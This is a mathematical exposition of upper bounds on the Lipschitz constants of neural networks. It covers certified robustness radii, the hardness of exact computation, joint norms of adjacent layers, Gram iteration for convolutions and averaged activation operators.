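# Lipschitz bounds for neural networks that treat several layers together

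## Lipschitz constants and the product of layer norms

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. The network's Lipschitz constant limits how far the output can move when the input moves. If the constant is 3, shifting the input by a distance of 0.1 shifts the output by at most 0.3. Interest in this number grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described adversarial examples, which look the same to a person as an ordinary image but which a network classifies wrongly. If a network's Lipschitz constant is small and known, we can compute a size below which changes to the input cannot cause this failure.

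No practical method computes the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, so researchers compute upper bounds. The oldest is the product of the layer norms, which takes little computation but is usually far too large. Bounds that treat several layers together are meant to remove some of the excess.

### The network and its Lipschitz constant

A feed-forward network with m layers applies a matrix, a shift and a nonlinear function at each layer in turn:

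T(x) = R_m(W_m ··· R_2(W_2 R_1(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) ··· + b_m).

Here W_i is the weight matrix of layer i, b_i is the bias vector, and R_i is the activation. Combettes and Pesquet (2019) work with networks of this form in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*. The most common activation is the ReLU, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces every negative coordinate with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Many classifiers have no activation after the last matrix, so R_m is the identity. Convolutional layers also fit this form, since a convolution is a linear map that one could write as a very large matrix.

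Let ‖x‖ be the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector. The Lipschitz constant of T is the smallest L for which

‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

Any larger number satisfies the inequality too, and is a Lipschitz bound.

The Lipschitz constant of the map x ↦ Wx + b is exactly the spectral norm ‖W‖, because the bias cancels and the outputs for inputs x and y differ by W(x − y). The spectral norm is the greatest length that Wx can have when x has length 1, or equivalently the largest singular value of W. The standard way to compute it is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and then by W's transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector settles on the direction that W stretches most. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) shows how to get both multiplications from the automatic differentiation in ordinary deep-learning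 software, so the user never has to write a convolution out as a matrix.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

A classifier gives each class i a score z_i(x), its logit, and predicts the class y with the highest score. The prediction survives a change δ to the input as long as every difference z_y − z_i stays positive. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, derive a safe size for δ from this. If the difference z_y − z_i has Lipschitz bound L_i, then it can fall by at most L_i‖δ‖, and so it stays positive while ‖δ‖ is below (z_y(x) − z_i(x)) / L_i. Every rival class has to meet this condition, so the safe distance is

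r(x) = the smallest value, over classes i other than y, of (z_y(x) − z_i(x)) / L_i.

This is a certified radius: no input closer to x than r(x) gets a different label.

Suppose a classifier scores an image 4 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1 for fox, and the cat–dog and cat–fox differences have Lipschitz bounds 3 and 10. Dividing each difference by its bound gives 1.5/3 = 0.5 and 3/10 = 0.3, and the certified radius is the smaller value, 0.3. Fox limits the radius, although dog is the runner-up, because the bound on the cat–fox difference is much larger. If a cruder method gives bounds of 9 and 30 for the same differences, the certified radius drops to 0.1. The network is as robust as before, but the guarantee is weaker, which is the practical reason to want tighter bounds.

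One can also use a single bound L for the whole vector of scores. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) then gives the radius as the margin (the lead of the top score over the next) divided by L√2. The √2 is the length of the vector with one entry 1, one entry −1 and the rest 0, whose inner product with the scores is the difference between two of them. With L = 8 in the example, the radius would be 1.5/(8√2) ≈ 0.13, well short of 0.3. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) takes an intermediate approach, using one bound for everything before the last layer and multiplying it by the distance between the two classes' rows in the last matrix.

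The margin alone does not indicate how robust a network is. Multiplying all of the network's scores by 100 also multiplies every margin and the Lipschitz constant by 100, so the radius does not change.

### The layer-product bound

The simplest bound uses two facts. First, common activations never increase distances, so ‖R_i(u) − R_i(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖. For the ReLU, this holds in each coordinate because replacing negative numbers with zero cannot move two numbers further apart. Second, the spectral norm is submultiplicative, so ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖. This holds because B stretches a vector by at most ‖B‖ and A stretches the result by at most ‖A‖.

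Take two vectors u and v that enter layer i. They leave it at a distance of

‖R_i(W_i u + b_i) − R_i(W_i v + b_i)‖ ≤ ‖W_i u − W_i v‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖ ‖u − v‖.

The first inequality drops the activation and the second is the definition of the norm. Apply the same step to every layer, from the first to the last, and the factors multiply just as they do for a product of matrices:

‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ ‖W_m‖ ··· ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ ‖x − y‖.

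The layer-product bound is the product ‖W_m‖···‖W_1‖. Scaman and Virmaux trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who computed each layer's norm for a trained image classifier. Szegedy and colleagues also pointed out that a small product rules out adversarial examples within some distance, but a large product does not prove that any exist.

The product tends to be large for real networks. Scaman and Virmaux obtained 3.62 × 10^7 for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. With that bound, a lead of 10 between the top two scores would certify a radius of about 2 × 10^-7, which is too small to be useful for images. They thought the true constant was probably far smaller, but could not say by how much.

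### Why the exact constant is out of reach

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into regions, and within each region a fixed set of units is active and the network is an affine map x ↦ Ax + c. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ‖A‖ over all regions. The straight line between two inputs crosses finitely many regions, and in each one the output moves by at most the largest ‖A‖ times the length of the segment in that region. Adding up the segments shows that the output moves by at most the largest ‖A‖ times the distance between the inputs. Two points inside the region with the largest ‖A‖, placed along the direction that A stretches most, attain this bound. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove this result for networks with one output, and Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, proves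 it for any number of outputs.

The difficulty is that a network with n hidden units can have up to 2^n matrices to consider. For two layers, the matrix on a region is A = W_2 D W_1, where D is diagonal with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. Their argument centres on a special case in which W_2 is a single row of ones and W_1 is an invertible matrix. Then W_2 D W_1 is the sum of those rows of W_1 whose units are on. Because W_1 is invertible, every on-off pattern occurs at some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that is a sum of a subset of the rows. Rows may reinforce or cancel each other, so whether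 a row belongs in the best subset depends on all the others. Finding that subset is a form of maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which has long been known to be NP-hard.

Even approximating the Lipschitz constant within a guaranteed factor is NP-hard once a network has three layers. It is already NP-hard to decide whether the output of a two-layer network with one output ever exceeds zero. If we feed that output into one more ReLU unit, the new network has Lipschitz constant 0 when the output never exceeds zero, and a positive constant otherwise. Any method that approximated the constant within a guaranteed factor, however large, would therefore tell the two cases apart. Froese and colleagues add that listing all the regions is close to the best possible general algorithm, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. According to *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz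 Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026), even deep ReLU networks that take a single number as input admit no polynomial-time approximation with a ratio below 22/21, unless P = NP.

So every bound that can be computed in polynomial time must be far too large for some networks of three or more layers. Such a bound may still do well on the networks people train, and bounds can still be compared with each other, but none can be guaranteed to stay within a fixed factor, such as ten, of the true constant.

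### Certificates and estimates

A certificate is a proven upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant, such as the layer-product bound. Sampling inputs at random and recording the largest norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives, equal to A on each region) gives only a lower bound, because the samples may all miss the worst region. This estimate can't be used to certify a radius, since underestimating the constant would make the radius too large.

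Comparing samples with one another can greatly underestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the constant computed from local analysis around the samples was about three orders of magnitude larger than the empirical one, and experiments confirmed that the network attains the local values. Comparisons between samples miss these values because the values are large only in a small neighbourhood of each sample.

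Scaman and Virmaux trained small ReLU networks, with two inputs and 20 units per layer, and measured both the Lipschitz constant and the product of layer norms. For networks this small, a fine grid over the input plane gives a value very close to the true constant.

| Layers | Best value on the data points | Simulated annealing | Grid search | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 4.55 | 6.56 | 33.04 |
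| 5 | 6.77 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 134.4 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 5.27 | 6.51 | 294.6 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 5.77 | 17.1 | 19,248.2 |

The product of layer norms is five times too large at four layers and more than a thousand times too large at ten. Simulated annealing, a randomised search for the maximum, found only a third of the grid value at ten layers, even with two inputs. In high dimension, part of the gap between a certificate and a sampled estimate may therefore arise because the estimate is too low.

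The Lipschitz constant of a small network can still be computed exactly. Splittgerber's algorithm splits the input space into smaller and smaller parts and discards those whose upper bound is below a value it has found elsewhere. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but a user can stop it at any time and still have valid upper and lower bounds. It is well suited to benchmarking faster methods.

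### Two networks small enough to check by hand

We evaluate every later bound on two networks. Each has two weight matrices, with a ReLU between them and no activation at the end.

The diagonal network x ↦ W_2 ReLU(W_1 x), with W_1 = diag(3, 1) and W_2 = diag(1, 3), has Lipschitz constant 3. The first matrix triples the first coordinate and the second matrix triples the second, so the output is 3 ReLU(x). Each matrix has norm 3, so the product of layer norms gives a bound of 9.

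The cancelling network maps a number x to ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The output is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 afterwards, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Its first matrix W_1 is the column (1, 1), with bias (0, −1), and W_2 is the row (1, −1). Both have norm √2, so the product of the layer norms is 2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) makes the same point with the absolute value, written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function also has constant 1, but the product of its layer norms is 2 when the largest coordinate measures distance.

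In the diagonal network, the product of layer norms exceeds the Lipschitz constant because the directions that the two layers stretch most do not line up. W_1 stretches the first coordinate most and W_2 the second, so no change in the input is stretched by a factor of 3 in both layers. The matrices in the cancelling network are also misaligned. W_1 maps an input change t to (t, t), while W_2 responds most strongly to changes along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1).

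Misalignment alone does not justify a smaller bound if all we know about the activation is that it never increases distances. Swapping two coordinates preserves distances, and if a swap replaced the ReLU in the diagonal network, the second layer would triple the coordinate that the first layer had already tripled, giving a true constant of 9. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate also preserves distances, and in the cancelling network it would turn (t, t) into (t, −t) and the output into 2t. For any pair of matrices, some distance-preserving linear map attains the full product. The layer-product bound is therefore the best possible for an activation that could be any map that never increases distances, and improving on it requires using other properties of real activations.

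The ReLU cannot swap coordinates or flip signs. When one coordinate of its input changes by s, the same coordinate of its output changes by an amount between 0 and s. In the cancelling network, a change of (t, t) becomes (at, bt) with a and b between 0 and 1, so the output changes by (a − b)t, which has size at most |t|. Combettes and Pesquet build their bounds on a weaker form of this property, averagedness, which also covers activations that mix coordinates.

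## Norms of products of adjacent weight matrices

The layer-product bound ignores misalignment between layers. The norm of the matrix product, ‖W_2W_1‖, accounts for it and so can be far smaller than ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, expect matrices to partly cancel when multiplied, and give this as one reason a bound built from such norms could be well below the layer product. How much the matrices cancel depends on the directions each one stretches most.

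### When two matrices stretch less together

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. Each term multiplies the input's component along v by σ and outputs the result along u. The input directions v are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions u. The largest σ is the spectral norm. For layer k, let v_k and u_k be the input and output directions for the largest σ, and let r_k be the second-largest σ divided by the largest.

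If both matrices have rank one, each has a single term, and the product is

W_2W_1 = ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ (v_2·u_1) u_2v_1ᵀ.

If W_1 and W_2 have rank one, the norm of W_2 W_1 is ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ |v_2·u_1|, where |v_2·u_1| is the absolute cosine of the angle between u_1, the output direction of W_1, and v_2, the input direction of W_2. This joint norm is half the product of the individual norms when the angle is 60 degrees, and zero when it is 90 degrees.

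Other matrices have further terms that can carry a signal past the misalignment. Writing c for v_2·u_1, the ratio of the joint norm to the product of the norms satisfies

|c| ≤ ‖W_2W_1‖ / (‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖) ≤ √(1 − (1 − c²)(1 − r_1²)(1 − r_2²)).

The lower limit comes from feeding in v_1. For the upper limit, split a vector z into its part along v_2 and the rest. W_2 stretches the part along v_2 by ‖W_2‖ and the rest by at most r_2‖W_2‖, and the two results are perpendicular, so

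‖W_2z‖² ≤ ‖W_2‖² (r_2²‖z‖² + (1 − r_2²)(v_2·z)²).

Let z = W_1x, where x has length 1. Then ‖z‖ is at most ‖W_1‖, and v_2·z equals (W_1ᵀv_2)·x, which is at most ‖W_1ᵀv_2‖. Splitting v_2 in the same way for W_1ᵀ shows that ‖W_1ᵀv_2‖² is at most ‖W_1‖²(r_1² + (1 − r_1²)c²). Substituting both bounds gives the upper limit.

In the diagonal network, c is 0 and both r_k are 1/3, so the ratio can be at most 0.46. The actual ratio is 1/3, because the product of the matrices is 3 times the identity, which has norm 3, and the product of their norms is 9.

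The upper limit guarantees a gain only if each matrix has one dominant direction. If W_1 is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, it stretches every direction equally, and ‖W_2W_1‖ equals ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ for any W_2. Large square matrices with independent random entries have a second singular value almost as large as the first, so the upper limit guarantees almost no gain for them. But random-matrix theory predicts that the norm of the product is about 0.65 times the product of the norms for two such matrices, and about 0.12 times for five.

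### What an activation in between changes

For the cancelling network, W_2W_1 is the row (1, −1) times the column (1, 1), which is 0. The network's Lipschitz constant is 1, so the norm of the product is not a valid upper bound on it.

This is because W_2W_1 describes the network only where every ReLU is on. In the cancelling network that is the region x > 1, where the output is flat. Between 0 and 1 only one unit is on, so nothing cancels its contribution. If some input switches on every unit of a two-layer ReLU network, ‖W_2W_1‖ is therefore a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

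The shortfall can be large in wide layers. If u_1 and v_2 are independent random directions in n dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 for n = 256. A ReLU can raise this overlap by switching off the coordinates where u_1 and v_2 have opposite signs, which leaves only positive terms in their inner product. Scaman and Virmaux proved that this larger overlap, which their SeqLip method uses, tends to 1/π ≈ 0.32 as n grows. A certificate has to allow for such switching, and the averaged-activation bound does so with a weighted sum that includes both norms of products of weight matrices and products of their norms.

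When two linear maps have no nonlinearity between them, the Lipschitz constant of their composition is exactly ‖W_2W_1‖. This applies to average pooling followed by a convolution. It also applies to a convolution followed by batch normalisation after training, because the normalisation then only rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts.

Suppose a signal x_1, …, x_8 lies on a ring, so that x_1 follows x_8. The sliding mean y_i = (x_i + x_{i+1})/2 has norm 1, which a constant signal attains. The difference filter z_i = y_i − y_{i+1} has norm 2, which the alternating signal y_i = (−1)^i attains, but the sliding mean turns an alternating signal into zero. The merged filter z_i = (x_i − x_{i+2})/2 has norm 1, which is half the product of the two norms.

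Merging average pooling with the layer after it does not tighten the bound when the pooling windows are separate. If each output averages its own k inputs, the rows of the pooling matrix P are orthogonal and have length 1/√k. Then PPᵀ = I/k, so ‖WP‖ = ‖W‖/√k = ‖W‖ ‖P‖ for every W that follows. Merging can help if the windows overlap or if the pooling comes after the convolution.

### Computing the norm of a product

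Multiplying out W_2W_1 is easy for small dense layers. Convolutions have very large matrices, but the power method works on their product much as it does on a single layer. Each round applies W_1, W_2, W_2ᵀ and W_1ᵀ, in that order, to a unit vector x. Over successive rounds, ‖W_2W_1x‖ approaches the joint norm. For more than two layers, each round applies more matrices.

Automatic differentiation can supply the transposes here too. Scaman and Virmaux note that for an affine function f(x) = Mx + b, the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² is MᵀMx. The function f can be a single linear layer or a chain of them.

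A network with m layers has m(m+1)/2 runs of adjacent layers, counting single layers. The bound of Fazlyab and colleagues needs a number of norms that grows with the square of the depth, but they compute them in parallel on a GPU, so the time grows only linearly with depth. For one architecture, they also had to change the padding of some convolutions because the sizes did not match during power iteration.

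The power method can't guarantee an upper bound on the norm, because its estimate is the stretch of one particular x, which never exceeds the norm and usually falls short of it. Each round shrinks the unwanted part of x, relative to the rest, by the squared ratio of the second singular value to the first, so convergence is slow when the two are close. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, tried it on 100 random 2000 × 1000 matrices. Full convergence took between 90 and 5,000 rounds, and the estimate stayed below the true norm throughout. If ten norms are each 1% too low, their product is almost 10% too low.

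The same paper introduces Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Starting from G^(1) = G, it repeatedly replaces the matrix by its Gram matrix,

G^(t+1) = G^(t)ᵀ G^(t),

with the conjugate transpose if the entries are complex. Each step squares all the singular values, so those of G^(t) are the singular values σ_i of G raised to the power 2^(t−1). The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Hence

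‖G^(t)‖_F^(2^(1−t)) = (Σ_i σ_i^(2^t))^(1/2^t).

The sum includes the largest singular value, so the right-hand side is at least ‖G‖ at every step. As t grows, the largest term dominates the sum and the right-hand side converges to ‖G‖. With n nonzero singular values, it overestimates ‖G‖ by at most a factor of n^(1/2^t), which for n = 1000 is 31.6 at t = 1 and 1.007 at t = 10. On the random matrices above, Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 steps.

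The matrix diag(3, 1), with norm 3, shows both methods at work. The power method starts here from the direction (1, 1).

| Step | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 2 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 3 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

Repeated squaring soon overflows a computer's number format, so the algorithm divides G by its Frobenius norm before each squaring and keeps a running total r, which starts at 0 and becomes 2(r + log‖G‖_F) each time. After N squarings it returns ‖G‖_F^(2^−N) · exp(2^−N r), where the exponential factor undoes the scaling. Without that factor, the result would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) proved in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* that any matrix norm with ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ can replace the Frobenius norm and still give an upper bound at every step.

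Gram iteration has the drawback of requiring the explicit matrix. For two dense layers, one matrix multiplication gives G = W_2W_1, but convolutions require finding a form in which the matrix is small.

### Convolutions, frequency by frequency

On a ring, a convolution handles each frequency separately. A wave that goes in comes out as the same wave, with a different height and phase. For the sliding mean and the difference filter on eight points, the factors by which the height changes are:

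| Waves around the ring | Sliding mean | Difference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each filter's norm is the largest entry in its column. The mean filter peaks at the lowest frequency and the difference filter at the highest, so the largest entry in the last column is 1, not 2.

Images with several channels work the same way if the padding is circular, meaning that the filter wraps around from one edge of the image to the other. The Fourier transform turns a convolution on n × n images into n² separate blocks, one for each frequency f. Each block D_f has as many rows as the layer has output channels and as many columns as it has input channels, and the layer's norm is the largest ‖D_f‖. Two successive layers use the same waves, so their blocks multiply frequency by frequency:

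‖W_2W_1‖ = max over f of ‖D_f^(2) D_f^(1)‖.

The product of the layer norms takes each layer's maximum over frequencies separately. The joint norm is smaller if the layers peak at different frequencies. It can also be smaller if they peak at the same frequency, because the first layer's top output direction and the second layer's top input direction within that frequency's block, both mixtures of channels, may be misaligned.

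Running Gram iteration on every block gives a certified upper bound on the joint norm. Delattre and colleagues timed the single-layer version on the convolutions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. It took 0.04 seconds and gave the same network bound as full singular value decompositions, which took 185 seconds. Computing the joint norm adds only one multiplication of small matrices at each frequency.

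Most networks pad with zeros instead, so the blocks no longer describe the layer exactly. The norm of a single zero-padded convolution is at most the largest ‖D_f‖ over all real frequencies, but the n² blocks cover only a grid of frequencies, and the peak may lie between grid points. Delattre and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the bound after t steps by (1/(1 − α))^(2^−t), where α = 2^t⌊k/2⌋/n for filters of width k, and n must exceed 2^t⌊k/2⌋. With 32 × 32 images, filters of width 3 and t = 3, α is 1/4 and the factor is about 1.04. The 2024 paper also gives a direct bound for zero padding, computed by convolving the filter with itself at each step, without forming the large matrix.

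The correction holds for one layer but not for the joint norm of two. Suppose the first layer copies a signal into two channels and shifts the second copy one place to the right, and the next layer shifts that copy back and subtracts the first. With circular padding the copies cancel, and the joint norm is 0. With zero padding the shift pushes the last value off the edge, so its unshifted copy is not cancelled, and the joint norm is 1. Multiplying by a factor cannot turn 0 into 1, so a certificate for zero-padded pairs has to account for the borders separately or use the product of the two norms.

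A stride greater than 1 makes the blocks wider. With stride 2, a layer keeps only every second output, and some waves of different frequency look the same at the remaining positions. Each output frequency therefore receives two input frequencies, or four in an image. The sliding mean with stride 2 is pooling over separate pairs. The contributions of its two input frequencies add up to the same total at every output frequency, so the difference filter after it acts at full strength. The joint norm and the product of the norms are both √2, which gives a ratio of 1, compared with one half for the same filters at stride 1.

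### Whether trained layers line up

Gains on random matrices are weak evidence of gains on trained ones, because training can align the layers' directions. The clearest theorem is in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018). It covers networks with no activations and a single output, trained on two linearly separable classes with a loss that always falls as the margin grows. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the norm of every layer grows without limit. Each matrix divided by its Frobenius norm approaches rank one, and |v_{k+1}·u_k| tends to 1 for each pair of adjacent layers. In the limit, the layer product is exact, so merging layers gains nothing. Similar results hold for gradient descent with suitably decreasing steps.

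The cause is a quantity that gradient flow conserves. In a linear network, W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} and W_kW_kᵀ change at the same rate, so their difference stays at its initial value. If that difference is zero, the input directions and singular values of W_{k+1} match the output directions and singular values of W_k, and ‖W_{k+1}W_k‖ equals the product of the norms exactly. Otherwise the difference stays fixed while the matrices grow, and it matters less and less. Ji and Telgarsky make this quantitative:

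(v_{k+1}·u_k)² ≥ 1 − C/‖W_{k+1}‖²,

where C depends only on the initial weights. With C = 5 and a norm of 10, the cosine is at least 0.97.

Some of this literature uses "alignment" more loosely. *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020), which extends the idea to several outputs, counts diagonal layers as aligned because they share their singular vectors. The diagonal network is aligned by that definition, although its joint norm is only a third of the product of the norms. The joint norm equals the product only if the directions that the two layers stretch most also coincide.

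A linear network doesn't need this analysis in practice, since one can multiply all its matrices together. With ReLUs between the layers, only the difference between the layers' squared Frobenius norms is conserved. This relates the layers' sizes but not their directions, so whether the directions still align must be tested empirically. Ji and Telgarsky report a preliminary experiment in which a form of alignment also appears in AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10.

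In *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Lee (2026) studied five-layer ReLU networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 113, with 512 networks for each of two training methods. Neighbouring layers align during training, meaning that the strongest output patterns of one become the strongest input patterns of the next. For the method that adds noise to each gradient step, Lee derives that weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, aligns two layers when the neurons between them switch on and off together. This fits the linear theory, because neurons that switch together multiply the signal by a single factor of one or zero.

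These networks start from orthogonal matrices times a constant, so at first the norm of the product of any two adjacent matrices equals the product of their norms, whether or not their singular directions align. Under AdamW, the stable rank of layers 2 to 5 (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) falls from 256, or 113 for the last layer, to about 6 or 7 within 4,000 steps. The top singular direction then accounts for only about 15% of that sum, so the norm of the product depends on how several leading directions align, not just the first.

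Larger networks show much less alignment. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the top directions of neighbouring layers align slightly soon after training begins, and that the alignment then becomes more diffuse. It is clearer between a transformer's query and key matrices, which the network multiplies together to compute how much each position in a text draws on the others. These two matrices can be merged exactly because no nonlinear function separates them, but their alignment reduces how much merging can tighten the bound. Merging appears to have more room to tighten the bound for layers separated by activations, though weak alignment of the top directions guarantees an improvement only if those directions dominate.

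Training can also have the opposite effect. Fazlyab and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that depends on a bound containing norms of products of weight matrices. The penalty is smaller when neighbouring layers cancel each other's largest stretch.

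## Averaged operators and the activation functions that qualify

A map that never increases distances is nonexpansive. As the coordinate swap and the sign flip showed, this property alone is too weak to improve on the layer product. Combettes and Pesquet therefore ask for more: the activation R must be a blend of the identity map Id, which returns its input unchanged, and some nonexpansive map Q,

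R = (1−α)·Id + α·Q, with α between 0 and 1.

An operator R is α-averaged, for α between 0 and 1, if R = (1 − α)Id + αQ, where Id is the identity and Q is nonexpansive. R is the identity when α = 0 and can be any nonexpansive map when α = 1. A ½-averaged map is firmly nonexpansive. An α-averaged map is also averaged for every larger α, so we use the smallest such α and call it the map's constant.

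The ReLU is the model case:

ReLU(t) = ½t + ½|t|.

The ReLU can be written as t/2 + |t|/2, which equals t for positive t and 0 for negative t. The absolute value is nonexpansive, so the ReLU is firmly nonexpansive, and so is a whole layer of ReLUs. Half of the signal passes through unchanged, and the other half passes through a map that could in principle flip signs. The averaged-activation bound uses this split at every layer.

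### What averagedness adds

For two inputs x and y, let d = x − y be the change in the input and e = Rx − Ry the change in the output. By definition, e = (1−α)d + αq, where ‖q‖ ≤ ‖d‖, so e lies in a ball with centre (1−α)d and radius α‖d‖. When α = 1, the ball is centred at zero and e can point in any direction. The ball has d as a diameter when α = ½.

An equivalent condition is the inequality

‖Rx − Ry‖² + ((1−α)/α) ‖(x − Rx) − (y − Ry)‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖²,

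one of several forms that Combettes and Yamada (2014), in *Compositions and Convex Combinations of Averaged Nonexpansive Operators*, list. To derive it, solve the definition for q, which gives q = d − (d − e)/α. Expanding ‖q‖² ≤ ‖d‖² then gives

‖d − e‖² ≤ 2α d·(d − e).

Substitute this into ‖e‖² = ‖d‖² − 2d·(d − e) + ‖d − e‖², and the inequality follows. Every step also works in reverse.

The second term of the inequality measures how much the activation alters the change that passes through it. A nonexpansive map (α = 1) can turn a change in any direction without shortening it, but when α is below 1, any alteration shortens the change. A firmly nonexpansive map (α = ½) that turns a change by an angle φ leaves at most cos φ of its length, so a 60-degree turn at least halves the length and a 90-degree turn reduces it to zero. With α = ¾, a change turned by 90 degrees can keep up to √(2α −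 1) ≈ 0.71 of its length.

Swapping two coordinates turns d = (1, 0) into e = (0, 1). Both vectors have squared norm 1 and ‖d − e‖² = 2, so the inequality holds only if (1−α)/α is zero, which means α = 1. The same argument shows that every orthogonal matrix other than the identity has constant 1, including rotations, reflections and permutations. Song and Wang (2025) prove this in *On Bauschke-Bendit-Moursi modulus of averagedness and classifications of averaged nonexpansive operators*.

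### Functions of one variable

For a function of one variable, averagedness is a condition on slopes. The slope between two points is the change in the output divided by the change in the input. A nonexpansive Q has slopes between −1 and 1, so R = (1−α)t + αQ(t) has slopes between 1−2α and 1. Conversely, if all slopes of R lie in that range, then Q = (R − (1−α)t)/α has slopes between −1 and 1, and R is α-averaged. If s is the lowest slope of R and no slope exceeds 1, the constant is therefore

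α = (1 − s)/2.

The averagedness constant measures how far the function can reverse a change in its input. Nondecreasing functions have s ≥ 0 and a constant of at most ½. A layer that applies such functions to its coordinates one by one has a constant equal to the largest of theirs.

### Proximity operators

Every increasing function with slopes of at most 1 (flat stretches allowed) is also a proximity operator, a standard tool of convex optimisation. The proximity operator of a convex function φ maps x to the y that minimises

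φ(y) + ½‖x − y‖².

The proximal operator of a convex function φ maps x to the y that minimises φ(y) + ½(y − x)², so it moves x towards smaller values of φ but penalises the distance moved. If φ is zero on the non-negative numbers and infinite on the negative ones, the minimiser is the non-negative number nearest to x, which is ReLU(x).

To see why the general claim holds, set the derivative of the expression to zero. This gives x = y + φ′(y), so the proximity operator is the inverse of y ↦ y + φ′(y). Now start from an increasing function ρ with slopes of at most 1. Its inverse has slopes of at least 1, so ρ⁻¹(y) − y is increasing. Any function with an increasing derivative is convex, so integrating ρ⁻¹(y) − y gives a convex φ whose proximity operator is ρ. Where ρ is flat, its inverse jumps and φ has a kink, and φ is infinite at values that lie outside the range of ρ. For tanh the recipe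 gives

φ(y) = y·arctanh(y) + ½ ln(1 − y²) − ½y² for |y| < 1.

Combettes and Pesquet (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*, work out φ in this way for more than a dozen activations.

Proximity operators are firmly nonexpansive in any number of dimensions, because x − Rx is a slope of φ at Rx, and slopes of a convex function satisfy e·(d − e) ≥ 0. Hence

‖d‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖d − e‖² + 2e·(d − e) ≥ ‖e‖² + ‖d − e‖²,

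which is the averagedness inequality with α = ½. This matters for activations that mix coordinates, for which slopes are not enough. Softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities, is a proximity operator once a constant vector is subtracted from its output, and the shift does not affect distances. Replacing every entry of a block by the block's mean is the projection onto vectors with equal entries, and projections are proximity operators too. This projection turns a change of (1, 0) into (½, ½), so the second coordinate moves although its input did not. A ReLU layer can never do that. Averagedness therefore ignores part of what we know about coordinate-wise activations, which the coordinate-wise bounds exploit.

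### The constants of common activations

The rule α = (1 − s)/2 gives the constants below. Those for the ELiSH, swish, Gaussian, sine and absolute value functions are also in Combettes and Pesquet's paper.

| Activation | Lowest slope | Constant α |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope a for negative inputs | a | (1−a)/2 |
| ReLU, tanh, softplus, ELU (scale at most 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
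| ELiSH × 10/11 | −0.071 | 0.536 |
| Swish × 10/11 | −0.091 | 0.545 |
| GELU ÷ 1.129 | −0.114 | 0.557 |
| Gaussian exp(−t²) | −0.858 | 0.929 |
| Sine, absolute value | −1 | 1 |

The slope of tanh approaches zero for large inputs without reaching it, and the constant is still ½. The Gaussian has slope −2t·exp(−t²), whose minimum is −√(2/e), at t = 1/√2, so its constant is (1 + √(2/e))/2. Swish is t/(1 + e^(−t)), and its lowest slope is −0.0998, near t = −2.4. Scaling swish by 10/11 gives a constant of 0.545, which the paper prints as 0.546. For negative t, ELiSH replaces swish with (e^t − 1)/(1 + e^(−t)), whose slope falls to −0.079 before the same scaling.

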